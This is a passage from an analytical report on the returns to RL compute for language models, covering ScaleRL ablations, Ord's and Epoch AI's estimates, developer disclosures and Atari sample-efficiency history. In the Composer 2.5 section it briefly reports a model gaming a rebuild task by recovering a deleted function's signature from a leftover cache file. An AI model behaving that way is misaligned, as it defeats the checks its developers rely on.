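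They treat the loss function as an exception, because both CISPO and GSPO reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO in the short tests. In the leave-one-out runs, however, switching to DAPO's loss hardly changed the ceiling, and every ceiling was within their 0.02 margin of error.

Overlap between the changes probably explains part of this. The 32-bit output layer helped GRPO and DAPO a great deal but made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of ScaleRL was in place, presumably because CISPO is less sensitive to the mismatch. If either change alone corrects most of the problem, removing one of them from the full recipe lowers performance only slightly.

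The short tests also measure the ceiling less reliably. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its rollouts were hitting the length limit. A low fitted ceiling may therefore partly reflect a run that was about to break down. The fit also uses few data points. Evaluations ran roughly every 150 GPU-hours, so a fit from 1,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours has about 17 points, many from the steep part of the curve.

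So the claim seems to hold for recipes that already work well, but not for weak ones. Fixing a faulty recipe can raise final performance, but only once. After that, most of the choices in these tests affect only speed, and the effect may be modest. When Khatri and colleagues refitted the curves with a common ceiling, the exponent was 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 with DAPO's loss. If the two versions had the same midpoint, DAPO's loss would need about 1.16 times as much compute to reach 90% of the total gain. At the fourfold yearly rate, compute grows by that much in less than six weeks. MiniMax, however, had measured CISPO as twice as fast as DAPO.

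Three changes, all involving scale, raised the ceiling of the full recipe. The larger batch raised it from 0.610 to 0.645. Allowing rollouts of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it to 0.645, but moved the midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter model with Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, raised it to 0.71. Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute.

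### Predicting longer runs

Khatri and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the first half of their longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. This was a fairly weak test because the curve had already flattened. With the assumed start of 0.30, it rises only from 0.62 to 0.64 in the second half, so even a forecast of no change would have missed by less than two points. The run with Scout was a somewhat stronger test. They fitted that curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000, and it rises by about three points between the two.

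Comparing the sigmoid with a power law, the usual choice in pre-training, provides better evidence for it. A power law fitted to the first half of the long run predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. When the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500, the power law's predicted ceiling fell to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645.

The curve describes one model trained on one set of problems. Most of the runs covered only mathematics, although a joint run on mathematics and code followed a clean curve in both subjects. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so results on them don't measure how well the gains carry over to other kinds of problems. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped rising early while the pass rate on the test problems kept improving.

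If a model makes most of its gain within a tenfold range of compute, running the same training for longer can't sustain progress through many tenfold increases. A leading developer whose models keep improving through such increases is probably also changing the tasks, the rollout length or the model itself.

Khatri and colleagues' runs were far smaller than those at the frontier. They note that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL on R1-Zero, about as many as their own longest run, though on older chips. Reflection AI's run used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or roughly 7 million GPU-hours. Ignoring differences between chips, that is about 70 times as much as Khatri and colleagues' longest run and more than 400 times as much as each of their leave-one-out runs.

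Some results also changed with the model. The 32-bit output layer barely mattered in the leave-one-out test on the 8-billion-parameter model, but it improved results on Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model. GSPO sometimes diverged partway through training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this on the smaller model but not on Scout, even though Alibaba's Qwen team had proposed GSPO partly to stabilise mixture-of-experts models. Scout was better at staying within the length limit, however, which removed one source of instability. Tests on a small model can therefore miss problems that appear in a large one, or show problems that the large one doesn't have.

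### Larger models, more rollouts and other tasks

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied model size more systematically. They trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, repeated each configuration three times, and tested on 500 held-out problems. If $L$ is the share of problems that a model of size $N$ fails, their law is

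$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}.$$

If $k$ were 0.1, ten times the compute would cut the failure rate by about a fifth. A model of size $N_0$ has half the maximum $k$, and a model three times as large has three quarters of the maximum. Larger models therefore learn more efficiently, but this advantage levels off, in this case above about 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the largest one early in training because it could make more updates.

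Tan and colleagues fitted a power law to models of up to 32 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the results of the 72-billion-parameter model. A law of the same form also fitted Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. But this law has no ceiling below 100%, while ScaleRL's sigmoid curves level off below that. The two studies probably disagree because a power law and a sigmoid look much the same while performance is still rising. All of Tan and colleagues' runs used GRPO, so their study shows how RL scales with model size but not whether a better algorithm keeps its lead in larger models.

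In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a sigmoid with a straight line in log compute. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO for 200 steps, fitted both curves, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two curves were often almost identical up to step 200. After that, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code flattened as the sigmoid predicted. So even with the same model and algorithm, they couldn't tell from a short run whether a ceiling was near.

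The predictions worked well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues point out that the ScaleRL and Qwen2.5 studies both validated their laws on problems from the training distribution. Outside that distribution, whether training helps or hurts can depend on the model. The same mathematics training had opposite effects on a Qwen model and a Gemma model on many other tasks. Tan and colleagues also found that RL on mathematics improved performance only slightly in coding and science and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

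The best settings can also change with the amount of compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide a fixed number of rollouts. The total is

$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M,$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems per update, $n$ the number of rollouts per problem and $M$ the number of updates. With few rollouts per problem, the model improved quickly and then levelled off. With many, it improved more slowly but for longer. The best $n$ therefore rose with compute, up to 512 on easier problems, and going as high as 2,048 brought no further benefit. On hard problems it levelled off at a smaller number. A developer who tuned $n$ in a small experiment would choose too few rollouts for a large run.

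ScaleRL's curves hardly changed with the number of rollouts per prompt, but Khatri and colleagues tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch constant. Cheng, Xie and colleagues covered a much wider range and found the same general pattern with three base models and with PPO, CISPO and GRPO, but the exact optimum varied. On easy problems, two of the models stopped improving or got worse at 128 rollouts per problem. Training with 512 rollouts led to overfitting when there were only 500 training problems instead of 6,000.

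The results also show that rewarding entropy and penalising movement away from the starting model worked best on easy problems, where the model otherwise became too certain too early, but made training unstable on hard problems. Whether these techniques help therefore depends on how difficult the problems are for the model, and the same problems are easier for a stronger model.

Pre-training also affects how performance scales with RL compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found in chess experiments that models with a lower pre-training loss performed better after the same amount of RL, and that this relationship became more regular as RL compute increased. Models pre-trained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Part of the improvement between two generations of a developer's models may therefore come from the base model,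 even if it appears during RL.

### Predictions in two video games

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested predictions over a much wider range of compute. They trained small networks to play two games, Starpilot and Craftax. They fitted their performance laws to budgets of $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP and checked the predictions at 10 and 100 times the largest budget. For these fits and predictions, they trained each configuration with 10 random seeds.

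The average game score doesn't track learning smoothly, which made it a poor basis for prediction, so the researchers gave the agents Elo ratings, as in chess. Two agents play the same level separately, and the one with the higher score wins. Results over a fixed set of levels determine the ratings. In Starpilot, under the fitted law, an agent gains 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so an agent trained with ten times as much compute as another should win on about 80% of levels.

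At ten times the fitted compute, the predicted win rates were wrong by about 6 percentage points, too high in Starpilot and too low in Craftax. At 100 times, both ratings were about 80 points below the prediction, an error of about 11 percentage points in win rate, which is quite accurate for a hundredfold extrapolation. But in Craftax, with configurations chosen using the laws, the last tenfold increase in compute added about 123 points, while the law predicted 224. Growth may have begun to slow, though two budgets are too few to be sure.

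In small-scale experiments on Craftax, a larger network beat a smaller one at $10^{14}$ FLOP, lost to it at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and won again at $10^{15}$. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues suggest that the agent first learns to fight enemies and then to enter a dungeon, where it can earn more reward. It stops using the first skill while learning the second, so they suggest the smaller network can reuse the same capacity, and it gets more practice for the same compute. They argue from this that no scaling law will hold for arbitrary RL environments, because the learning curve depends on how an environment's rewards interact with the learning algorithm.

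Language models can show similar breaks. On the programming puzzles invented by Sun, Cao and colleagues, a curve fitted to the 450 steps before the model's sudden success would have predicted continued failure. Smooth curves may be more typical when a model trains on thousands of varied problems, because sudden gains on individual problems happen at different times and average out. The DeepMind study can't show whether algorithms keep their ranking as compute grows, because it used only one algorithm, an older policy-gradient method with a critic.

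### Weak baselines, single runs and small tests

Some reported gains might not reappear if the experiments were carefully repeated, even at the original scale. Leon Ericsson, a blogger who reviewed the ScaleRL paper, complains of a flood of papers in 2025 that tested minor changes at minimal scale. He adds that the software frameworks differ in so many small ways that it is nearly impossible to tell what caused a gain. This is one person's opinion, but the ScaleRL experiments show how such gains can arise.

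A gain in a small experiment may come from comparing a new method with a badly tuned baseline. Khatri and colleagues found that DAPO's performance ceiling rises with its upper clip limit, then falls once the limit is too high. A rival method can therefore seem to raise the ceiling just because the researchers chose the wrong limit for DAPO. GSPO's published limits also worked poorly on their model, and limits about ten times as wide worked better. CISPO performed about the same with caps of 4, 5 and 8. That robustness helps a developer who can't afford to tune a large run, but it also gives CISPO an advantage in any comparison where the methods are tuned little.

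The precision of the output layer can distort comparisons in the same way. If the baseline lacks the 32-bit fix, any method that makes training less sensitive to numerical errors could produce a large gain, most of which would disappear once the fix was added. Khatri and colleagues also cite a study of models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in which LitePPO, a minimal combination of known techniques, beat the more complicated GRPO and DAPO.

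Random variation between training runs is large enough to hide many of the gains reported in this field, or to produce false gains of similar size. Three identical ScaleRL runs gave fitted ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 either way. Suppose 20 research groups each test a useless change with one run, and the difference from the baseline varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the best of the 20 results will be a gain of about 2.8 points. If only the groups with good results publish, readers will see a series of small improvements that don't exist.

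Small differences in pass rate look larger when expressed as compute savings. Near the ceiling of the small-batch ScaleRL curve, raising the pass rate from 0.595 to 0.605 takes about 1.8 times the compute, so a one-point difference due to chance would look like an 80% gain in efficiency.

Small test sets add another source of error. Suppose that two models disagree on six of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, and the new model is right on four of the six. It leads by 6.7 points, but if the two models were equally good, it would still be right on at least four of the six 34% of the time. On a test of 1,000 problems with the same proportions, the models would disagree on 200 and the new one would be right on about 133, which would almost never happen by chance. Averaging many attempts per problem, as many papers do, makes each model's score on the 30 problems more precise but doesn't show whether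 the lead would hold on 30 different problems.

Larger studies have some of these weaknesses too. Cheng, Xie and colleagues used 300 validation problems for each level of difficulty and fitted their curves only to checkpoints that set a new record, some of which were probably lucky. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues dealt with chance more carefully when choosing settings for their game agents. They repeatedly resampled their training runs, recorded the best settings each time, and fitted their laws to all of those settings instead of a single best one. That requires several runs of every configuration, which is practical for small game-playing networks but would multiply the computing time of a 16,000-GPU-hour language-model experiment.

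## What published training curves and developers' reports show

Developers run RL at a far larger scale than Khatri and colleagues could in their ScaleRL experiments, but they publish much less about it. The best-known evidence is OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, which Toby Ord used to estimate how much RL compute an improvement takes.

### Ord's estimate of the returns to RL compute

When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME problems, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute, the compute a finished model uses to answer. Ord observes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that both charts cover about a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, more RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while more inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%.

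The RL line is therefore about half as steep as the inference line, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the RL compute but 100 times the inference compute. The 10,000 figure is rounded up, since at 33 points per hundredfold increase, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,300 times the RL compute.

OpenAI's chart for o3 covers a wider range of compute, with three orders of magnitude for o1 and one more for o3. Over that range, the score rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a 60-point gain requires about 7,400 times the compute, so the two charts roughly agree.

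Ord also finds that o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score. This is what he would expect if ten times the RL compute improves scores as much as $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times the inference compute. He finds a similar gap between o3 and GPT-5 on two other benchmarks. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's RL compute, so this second comparison supports the rule only if GPT-5 used about ten times as much as o3.

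Ord also estimates how RL compares with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, estimate that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, an improvement the size of a GPT generation would take $1{,}000^2$, or 1,000,000, times the RL compute.

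The 1,000,000 figure is much less certain than the 10,000, because errors in the two exchange rates compound. If 100 times more training were equivalent to only 100 times more inference, the figure would be 10,000. Using the charts' actual ratio of slopes (33 to 60) instead of one half would reduce the 1,000,000 to about 280,000.

Ord estimates that RL compute had grown about a millionfold by November 2025, and that this at most doubled the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by nearly as much. He calculates that this would mean replacing each of the 200,000 GPUs in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size. He expected that a further 10 or 100 times more RL compute might bring another jump or two beyond GPT-5, and that after that, RL scaling would no longer be cheap.

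### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026, Epoch AI replied that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. Ord took his slopes from a few points on charts whose compute axes have no numbers, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. The missing numbers are a less serious problem than having so few points, because OpenAI later published a version of the o1 chart that labels relative compute and confirms the hundredfold range.

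Epoch AI's main objection is that a better algorithm can change the slope. ScaleRL's scores rise more than twice as steeply with the logarithm of compute as GRPO's do on comparable benchmarks. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient for o1 and o3, because RL was then a small part of the cost of training. Epoch AI thinks RL has probably improved considerably since then, in large part through better and more varied tasks and environments. Much of the effort has also gone into new domains, and gains there wouldn't appear on a curve of mathematics scores.

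RL can also enable a model to do tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute, and Ord's exchange rate doesn't apply to those tasks. Where either RL or more inference would work, Epoch AI agrees that inference often seems the more efficient way to use extra compute.

### What a doubled slope would be worth

If better methods have doubled the slope of OpenAI's curves, the increase in RL compute that Ord calculated would fall from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. With RL compute growing fourfold a year, reaching that level would take 3.3 years instead of 6.6. An improvement the size of a GPT generation would require 1,000 times the compute, which would take about five years to reach instead of ten.

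Doubling the slope still wouldn't restore the old pace. At 15.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, thousandfold yearly growth would add about 47 points a year, while fourfold growth adds about 9. With a doubled slope, fourfold growth would add about 19 points a year. The slope would have to be five times as steep for fourfold growth to match the old pace.

A doubled slope would, however, make it much easier for more RL to pay for itself. Suppose a training run divides its compute equally between pre-training and RL. Ten times as much RL makes the run 5.5 times as expensive and, by Ord's rule, cuts the tokens needed for a given result to a third. If the cost of running the model falls in proportion, the extra RL pays for itself only when running the model would otherwise cost nearly seven times as much as the original training run. With a doubled slope, three times as much RL would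 save as many tokens and only double the cost of training, so it would pay for itself when running the model would otherwise cost one and a half times as much as the original run.

But ScaleRL's lead over GRPO doesn't show that the slope at the largest developers has doubled. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what algorithm it used for o1, and that algorithm may already have been free of some of the faults that make GRPO a weak baseline.

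The slope of a ScaleRL curve also depends heavily on where one measures it. With the fitted values for the smaller batch and an assumed starting pass rate of 0.30, the slope at the curve's midpoint, around 2,500 GPU-hours, is 34 points per tenfold increase in compute. At ten times that compute, the slope is 1.6 points. OpenAI's curve kept rising fairly steadily over four orders of magnitude, so the two kinds of curve may not describe the same process. An algorithm that steepens the curve of a short run may bring the run to its ceiling sooner without speeding up progress across several generations of models.

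Ord has indirect evidence against a large hidden improvement. The other leading companies' reasoning models were roughly as good as OpenAI's, which suggested to him that none of them had found a notably better way to scale RL. However, this comparison dates from late 2025, and it wouldn't reveal an improvement that all the companies had made.

### How much compute individual models used

Only a few developers have published enough data for others to estimate the size of their RL runs. For several models, the best available figures come from outside analysts.

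| Model | RL compute | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under $10^{20}$ FLOP | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 H100-hours, or about $10^{23}$ FLOP | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP by one estimate, probably much less | About 20% by that estimate, 3–4% by GPU-hours |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Not disclosed | About equal, from a chart |
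| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | 20 times that of Composer 1 | More than 100%, for all post-training |

The 20% figure for DeepSeek-R1 is Ege Erdil's estimate, which Epoch AI cites. He assumed that RL generated about 2 trillion tokens and cost about $1 million. Training the base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

The lower share comes from comparing GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL on R1-Zero, the first version of R1. Training V3 cost about $6 million at $2 per GPU-hour, or about 3 million GPU-hours, so the RL run used 3–4% as many.

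Counting FLOP instead of GPU-hours can't explain this gap, because RL should account for a larger share of GPU-hours than of FLOP. To perform $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in 100,000 GPU-hours, each of DeepSeek's chips, which were no faster than H100s, would have had to run at about $1.7 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second. That is well above an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers and more than 80% of its peak with 8-bit numbers. The 100,000 hours exclude a further RL stage used to train R1 itself, but that stage would have to have been several times as long as the R1-Zero run to close the gap.

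Erdil's estimate is therefore probably too high. If the chips ran at 5–20% of peak speed, as Denain and Wu assume for RL, the R1-Zero run took about 2 to $7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or roughly 1–2% of V3's pre-training. A lower figure could also mean that RL compute had longer to keep growing quickly. Josh You used R1 as one of two examples when he estimated that RL used less than three orders of magnitude less compute than the largest training runs. If R1 used a tenth as much compute as he thought, and OpenAI's models were similar, RL compute had room to grow ten times more than he estimated, which would add about four months at the old pace.

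A good reasoning model may need little RL if it is first trained on a stronger model's reasoning, as the figures for Nvidia and Microsoft show. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning with RL for only 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. That is about 46,000 rollouts, fewer than in six of DAPO's batches. But Microsoft had first trained the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia had used reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The low figures therefore partly reflect distillation and don't show that either company had an unusually efficient RL algorithm.

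A chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 shows pre-training and RL compute for successive models. Ord reproduces the chart and reads the two amounts as about equal for Grok 4. In November 2025, he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that point but had not reached it.

### Cursor's twentyfold increase

Cursor's step from Composer 1 to Composer 1.5 is the closest thing to a public test of much more RL compute in a commercial product. Cursor reports that it scaled RL 20-fold on the same pre-trained model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists scores for both models, for Composer 2, and for Kimi K2.5, the open Moonshot AI model from which Cursor built Composer 2.

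| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 (20 times the RL) | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5, before Cursor's training | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Cursor's twentyfold increase added 6 to 9 points, or about 5 to 7 points per tenfold increase, compared with about 16 on OpenAI's curves. The benchmarks differ too much to conclude that Cursor's RL was less efficient, since a point may be much harder to gain on long coding tasks than on competition problems. But at fourfold growth a year, a twentyfold increase takes more than two years, which is a long time for a gain of this size.

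Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because Composer 1.5 also learned to summarise its own work when it ran out of context, which let it continue with longer tasks.

Changing the starting model had effects of a similar size. Without any of Cursor's training, Kimi K2.5 came within a point of Composer 1.5 on both public benchmarks, although it did much worse on Cursor's own. Cursor then trained Kimi K2.5 further, first mostly on code and then with RL, and its scores rose by 9 to 25 points. Cursor doesn't report how much of the gain came from each stage. But in a test on a smaller Qwen model, more of this continued pre-training led to a higher reward after an identical RL run, so RL can't account for the whole gain.

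Cursor trained Composer 2 with several improvements that researchers had earlier tested on small models. It removed GRPO's two divisions, as Dr. GRPO does, and its generators load new weights in the middle of a rollout, as in PipelineRL. It kept overlong rollouts because small-scale tests showed no benefit from ignoring them, although ignoring them had added 6 points in DAPO. Cursor also used 4-bit numbers in part of the model. The standard 4-bit format made RL diverge until Cursor gave each token its own scaling factor. A developer that already uses these methods can't count their gains again in a forecast of future progress.

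The report also has evidence on whether RL teaches a model anything new. During Composer 2's RL training, both the average score and the best score among several attempts rose. This suggests that a large run on varied tasks may avoid the fall in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues found. However, Cursor used only a limited number of attempts per task and compared checkpoints from a single run.

For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor kept Kimi K2.5 as the starting point but changed much of the training. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model came to solve most of its training problems during RL, so the company selected and created harder ones as the run went on. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model must rebuild it so that the original tests pass. The model sometimes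 avoided the intended work, for example by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

Cursor also used a form of self-distillation to assign credit in rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. A single call to a nonexistent tool, among hundreds of valid calls, barely affects the final reward. The training program therefore inserts a hint where the error occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model towards the probabilities it gives after reading the hint. The ordinary reward still applies to the whole rollout. This may help avoid the collapse researchers saw when they applied self-distillation to long mathematical reasoning, because the hint corrects a local mistake without revealing the solution. Cursor doesn't report how much the technique added.

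### Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi published unusually detailed costs for the two models it released in September 2026. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), RL cost $2.6 million for the Pro model and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash model. During RL, Pro's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and Flash's rose from 48.7 to 65.7, which is higher than Pro's score before RL.

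The Pro run made few updates, each from a very large batch. TuttoAndroid's *Xiaomi apre a tutti MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports 30 steps and about 750,000 rollouts in under six days. This agrees with the Chinese-language World Journal (世界新聞網) article *每小時成本超3萬美元 小米MiMo羅福莉直播大模型訓練過程*, which describes Xiaomi's live training page and reports about 2 billion tokens and 1,568 prompts per step, with 16 rollouts per prompt. Each rollout averaged about 80,000 tokens and cost about $3.50. Reflection AI's run had over 130 times as many rollouts.

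Large batches let Xiaomi spread the work over thousands of GPUs. They also reduce some of the overhead of pausing and resuming long rollouts. Unlike PipelineRL, Xiaomi's system rebuilds the cache of an unfinished rollout after every update, so having only 30 updates means fewer rebuilds.

Generating rollouts took 43.8% of the Pro run's cost, updates took 43.5%, and grading took 12.7%. Halving the cost of generation would therefore cut the total by only about 22%, and even eliminating it would cut the total by only about 44%. In the 8-billion-parameter runs that Iso and colleagues timed, generation took about 70% of the time, so the same speedup would have saved a larger share there.

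Xiaomi's figures don't show how efficient its algorithm is. The DeepSWE scores rise steadily with cumulative cost, but there is no run of the same model with an older algorithm for comparison. The improvement over the previous generation is even harder to explain, because Xiaomi increased RL compute, the variety of environments and the compute for grading at the same time. TuttoAndroid reports that Xiaomi's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, rose from 26 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro to 46 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

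### Separating compute from method

The same published scores are consistent with very different contributions from algorithms. If OpenAI used exactly the same method for o1 and o3, the slope of 15.5 points per tenfold increase in compute is the return to compute alone. If o3's method was instead three times as efficient, its effective compute was 30 times that of o1, and each tenfold increase in effective compute added only about 10.5 points. Better methods would then account for about a third of the gain, and compute alone would give worse returns than Ord estimated.

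Cursor says that each of a series of increases in compute made its models more capable. Capability did rise with each increase, but Composer 2 also had a new starting model, and Composer 2.5 had new tasks and a new source of feedback. Developers have little reason to change one thing at a time, since a product benefits from all of these changes. They also choose which runs and benchmarks to publish, so failed attempts to scale RL are likely to go unreported.

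To measure how much an algorithm contributes, a developer would have to train the same model on the same tasks with the old and new methods, ideally at several amounts of compute. Khatri and colleagues did this with runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, reversing six design choices one at a time would take six more full-scale runs and cost nearly $16 million.

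## The record of sample efficiency in deep reinforcement learning

Researchers in deep RL, the training of neural networks from rewards, have compared old and new methods on the same tasks since about 2015. They used small networks and video games, so the comparisons took far less compute than they would with a commercial language model. The results show how quickly a field related to language modelling found better algorithms. But the researchers mostly measured sample efficiency, which is how well an agent performs after a given amount of play, and this can improve even as the agent needs more compute.

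### The Atari benchmark

The best-known tests use games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent sees the screen, chooses one of up to 18 joystick actions for every four frames, and receives points as its reward. Each choice counts as one step. Because games award very different numbers of points, researchers convert scores to a common scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}.$$

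The human figure comes from professional testers who had practised each game for about two hours, so a score of 1 means human level.

A single easy game can dominate the average. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that its agent, EfficientZero, scored 414 points in Breakout, against 30.5 for a human and 1.7 for random play. The resulting normalised score of 14.3 accounts for more than a quarter of EfficientZero's average over 26 games. Researchers therefore often use the median or the interquartile mean (IQM), which averages the middle half of all runs.

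DQN, the agent that set the first standard on the Atari benchmark, trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play. A stricter version, Atari 100K, allows only 100,000 steps, each lasting four frames, on each of 26 games. At 60 frames per second, that is 111 minutes per game, about as much practice as the human testers had.

### From DQN to BBF

DQN trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After the agent receives a reward $r$ and reaches state $s'$, training moves the estimate towards

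$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. This target is valid whichever version of the agent chose the action, so DQN could store its experience and learn from it repeatedly. It made one update for every four steps.

Rainbow (2017) combined six improvements to DQN. For example, it more often replays the experiences that its network predicted worst, and it predicts a distribution of future rewards instead of an average. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, single out multi-step learning as one of the most important improvements. Multi-step learning adds up the actual rewards over $n$ steps before relying on the network's estimate, so a reward affects the estimated values of earlier actions sooner. A large $n$ speeds up learning but leaves larger errors at the end. After 10 million frames,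 Rainbow reaches an interquartile mean (IQM) score of 0.61 and DQN reaches 0.17, according to *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026).

Atari 100K then shifted attention to learning from very little play. Ye and colleagues give these medians for the same 26 games:

| Agent | Main addition | Play per game | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Replay of stored experience | 925 hours | 0.96 |
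| SimPLe | Practice inside a learned video model of the game | 2 hours | 0.14 |
| OTRainbow | Rainbow with settings retuned for little data | 2 hours | 0.20 |
| MuZero | Planning with a learned model | 2 hours | 0.23 |
| SPR | Predicting its own later representations of the game | 2 hours | 0.42 |
| EfficientZero | MuZero with a better-trained model | 2 hours | 1.09 |

A world model predicts what an action would lead to, so an agent can plan or practise without taking real steps. MuZero trains its model to predict only rewards, values and its own choices, which gives it little to learn from at each step. EfficientZero also compares the predicted next state, which consists of at least a few hundred numbers, with the one it actually observes. Without this comparison, its median score fell from 1.09 to 0.34. EfficientZero made two other changes. The score fell to 0.55 without the one that predicts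 rewards over several steps together, and to 0.84 without the one that corrects for old experience. The three drops add up to 1.54, more than EfficientZero's 0.86 lead over MuZero, so the changes must depend on one another.

BBF, by Schwarzer and colleagues, exceeded an IQM of 1 in 2023 without planning. It used a larger network and made eight updates per step, 32 times as many as DQN. Neither change works well by itself. An earlier agent, SR-SPR, got worse as its network grew, and agents that make many updates tend to overfit to their first experiences. BBF therefore moves part of its network halfway back to random weights every 40,000 updates and fully resets the rest. After each reset it lowers $n$ from 10 to 3, so it learns fast at first and makes smaller errors later. It also raises $\gamma$ from 0.97 to 0.997, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 74% of its value instead of 5%. These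 choices helped even more on 29 games outside the benchmark, so Schwarzer and colleagues hadn't simply fitted them to the 26 test games.

Several papers from 2026 report lower scores than BBF's. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists an IQM of 0.42 for its own method and 0.54 for DreamerV3, a world-model agent. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF networks together and averaged their estimates, which raised the IQM from 0.84 to 0.96. They made only two updates per step to save compute, so this result doesn't beat BBF's best score either. They mention strong results from EfficientZero V2, though, a world-model agent from 2024. Progress on this benchmark still seems to have slowed since agents reached human level, perhaps because researchers had less reason to work on it.

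### Doubling times

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) calculated rates of progress from such results. Dorner chose a fixed score, such as DQN's median on 57 Atari games, and used published training curves to find how many samples each later algorithm needed to reach it. The lowest number as of each paper's date counted as the state of the art. Dorner then fitted an exponential curve to these records to get the doubling time of sample efficiency.

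The study also covers simulated robots, which learn either from the exact positions and speeds of their parts or from images. The last two columns below convert the doubling times into yearly gains and into the time effective compute would take to grow tenfold. The tenfold figure assumes that raw compute grows fourfold a year and that every gain in sample efficiency counts fully as a gain in compute.

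| Tasks | Doubling time | Gain per year | Months to a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 10–18 months | 1.6–2.3 times | 12–15 |
| Robots, from positions and speeds | 5–24 months | 1.4–5.3 times | 9–16 |
| Robots, from images | 4–9 months | 2.5–8 times | 8–12 |

Without better algorithms, the tenfold increase would take about 20 months, whereas the step from o1 to o3 took about four. Even the fastest of these rates is therefore only about half the old pace. The tasks with that rate also had the shortest record, because their benchmark dates from 2018.

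Later Atari results fit the estimate fairly well. Almost seven years after DQN, EfficientZero came close to its performance with 500 times less data, which amounts to a doubling of sample efficiency every nine months.

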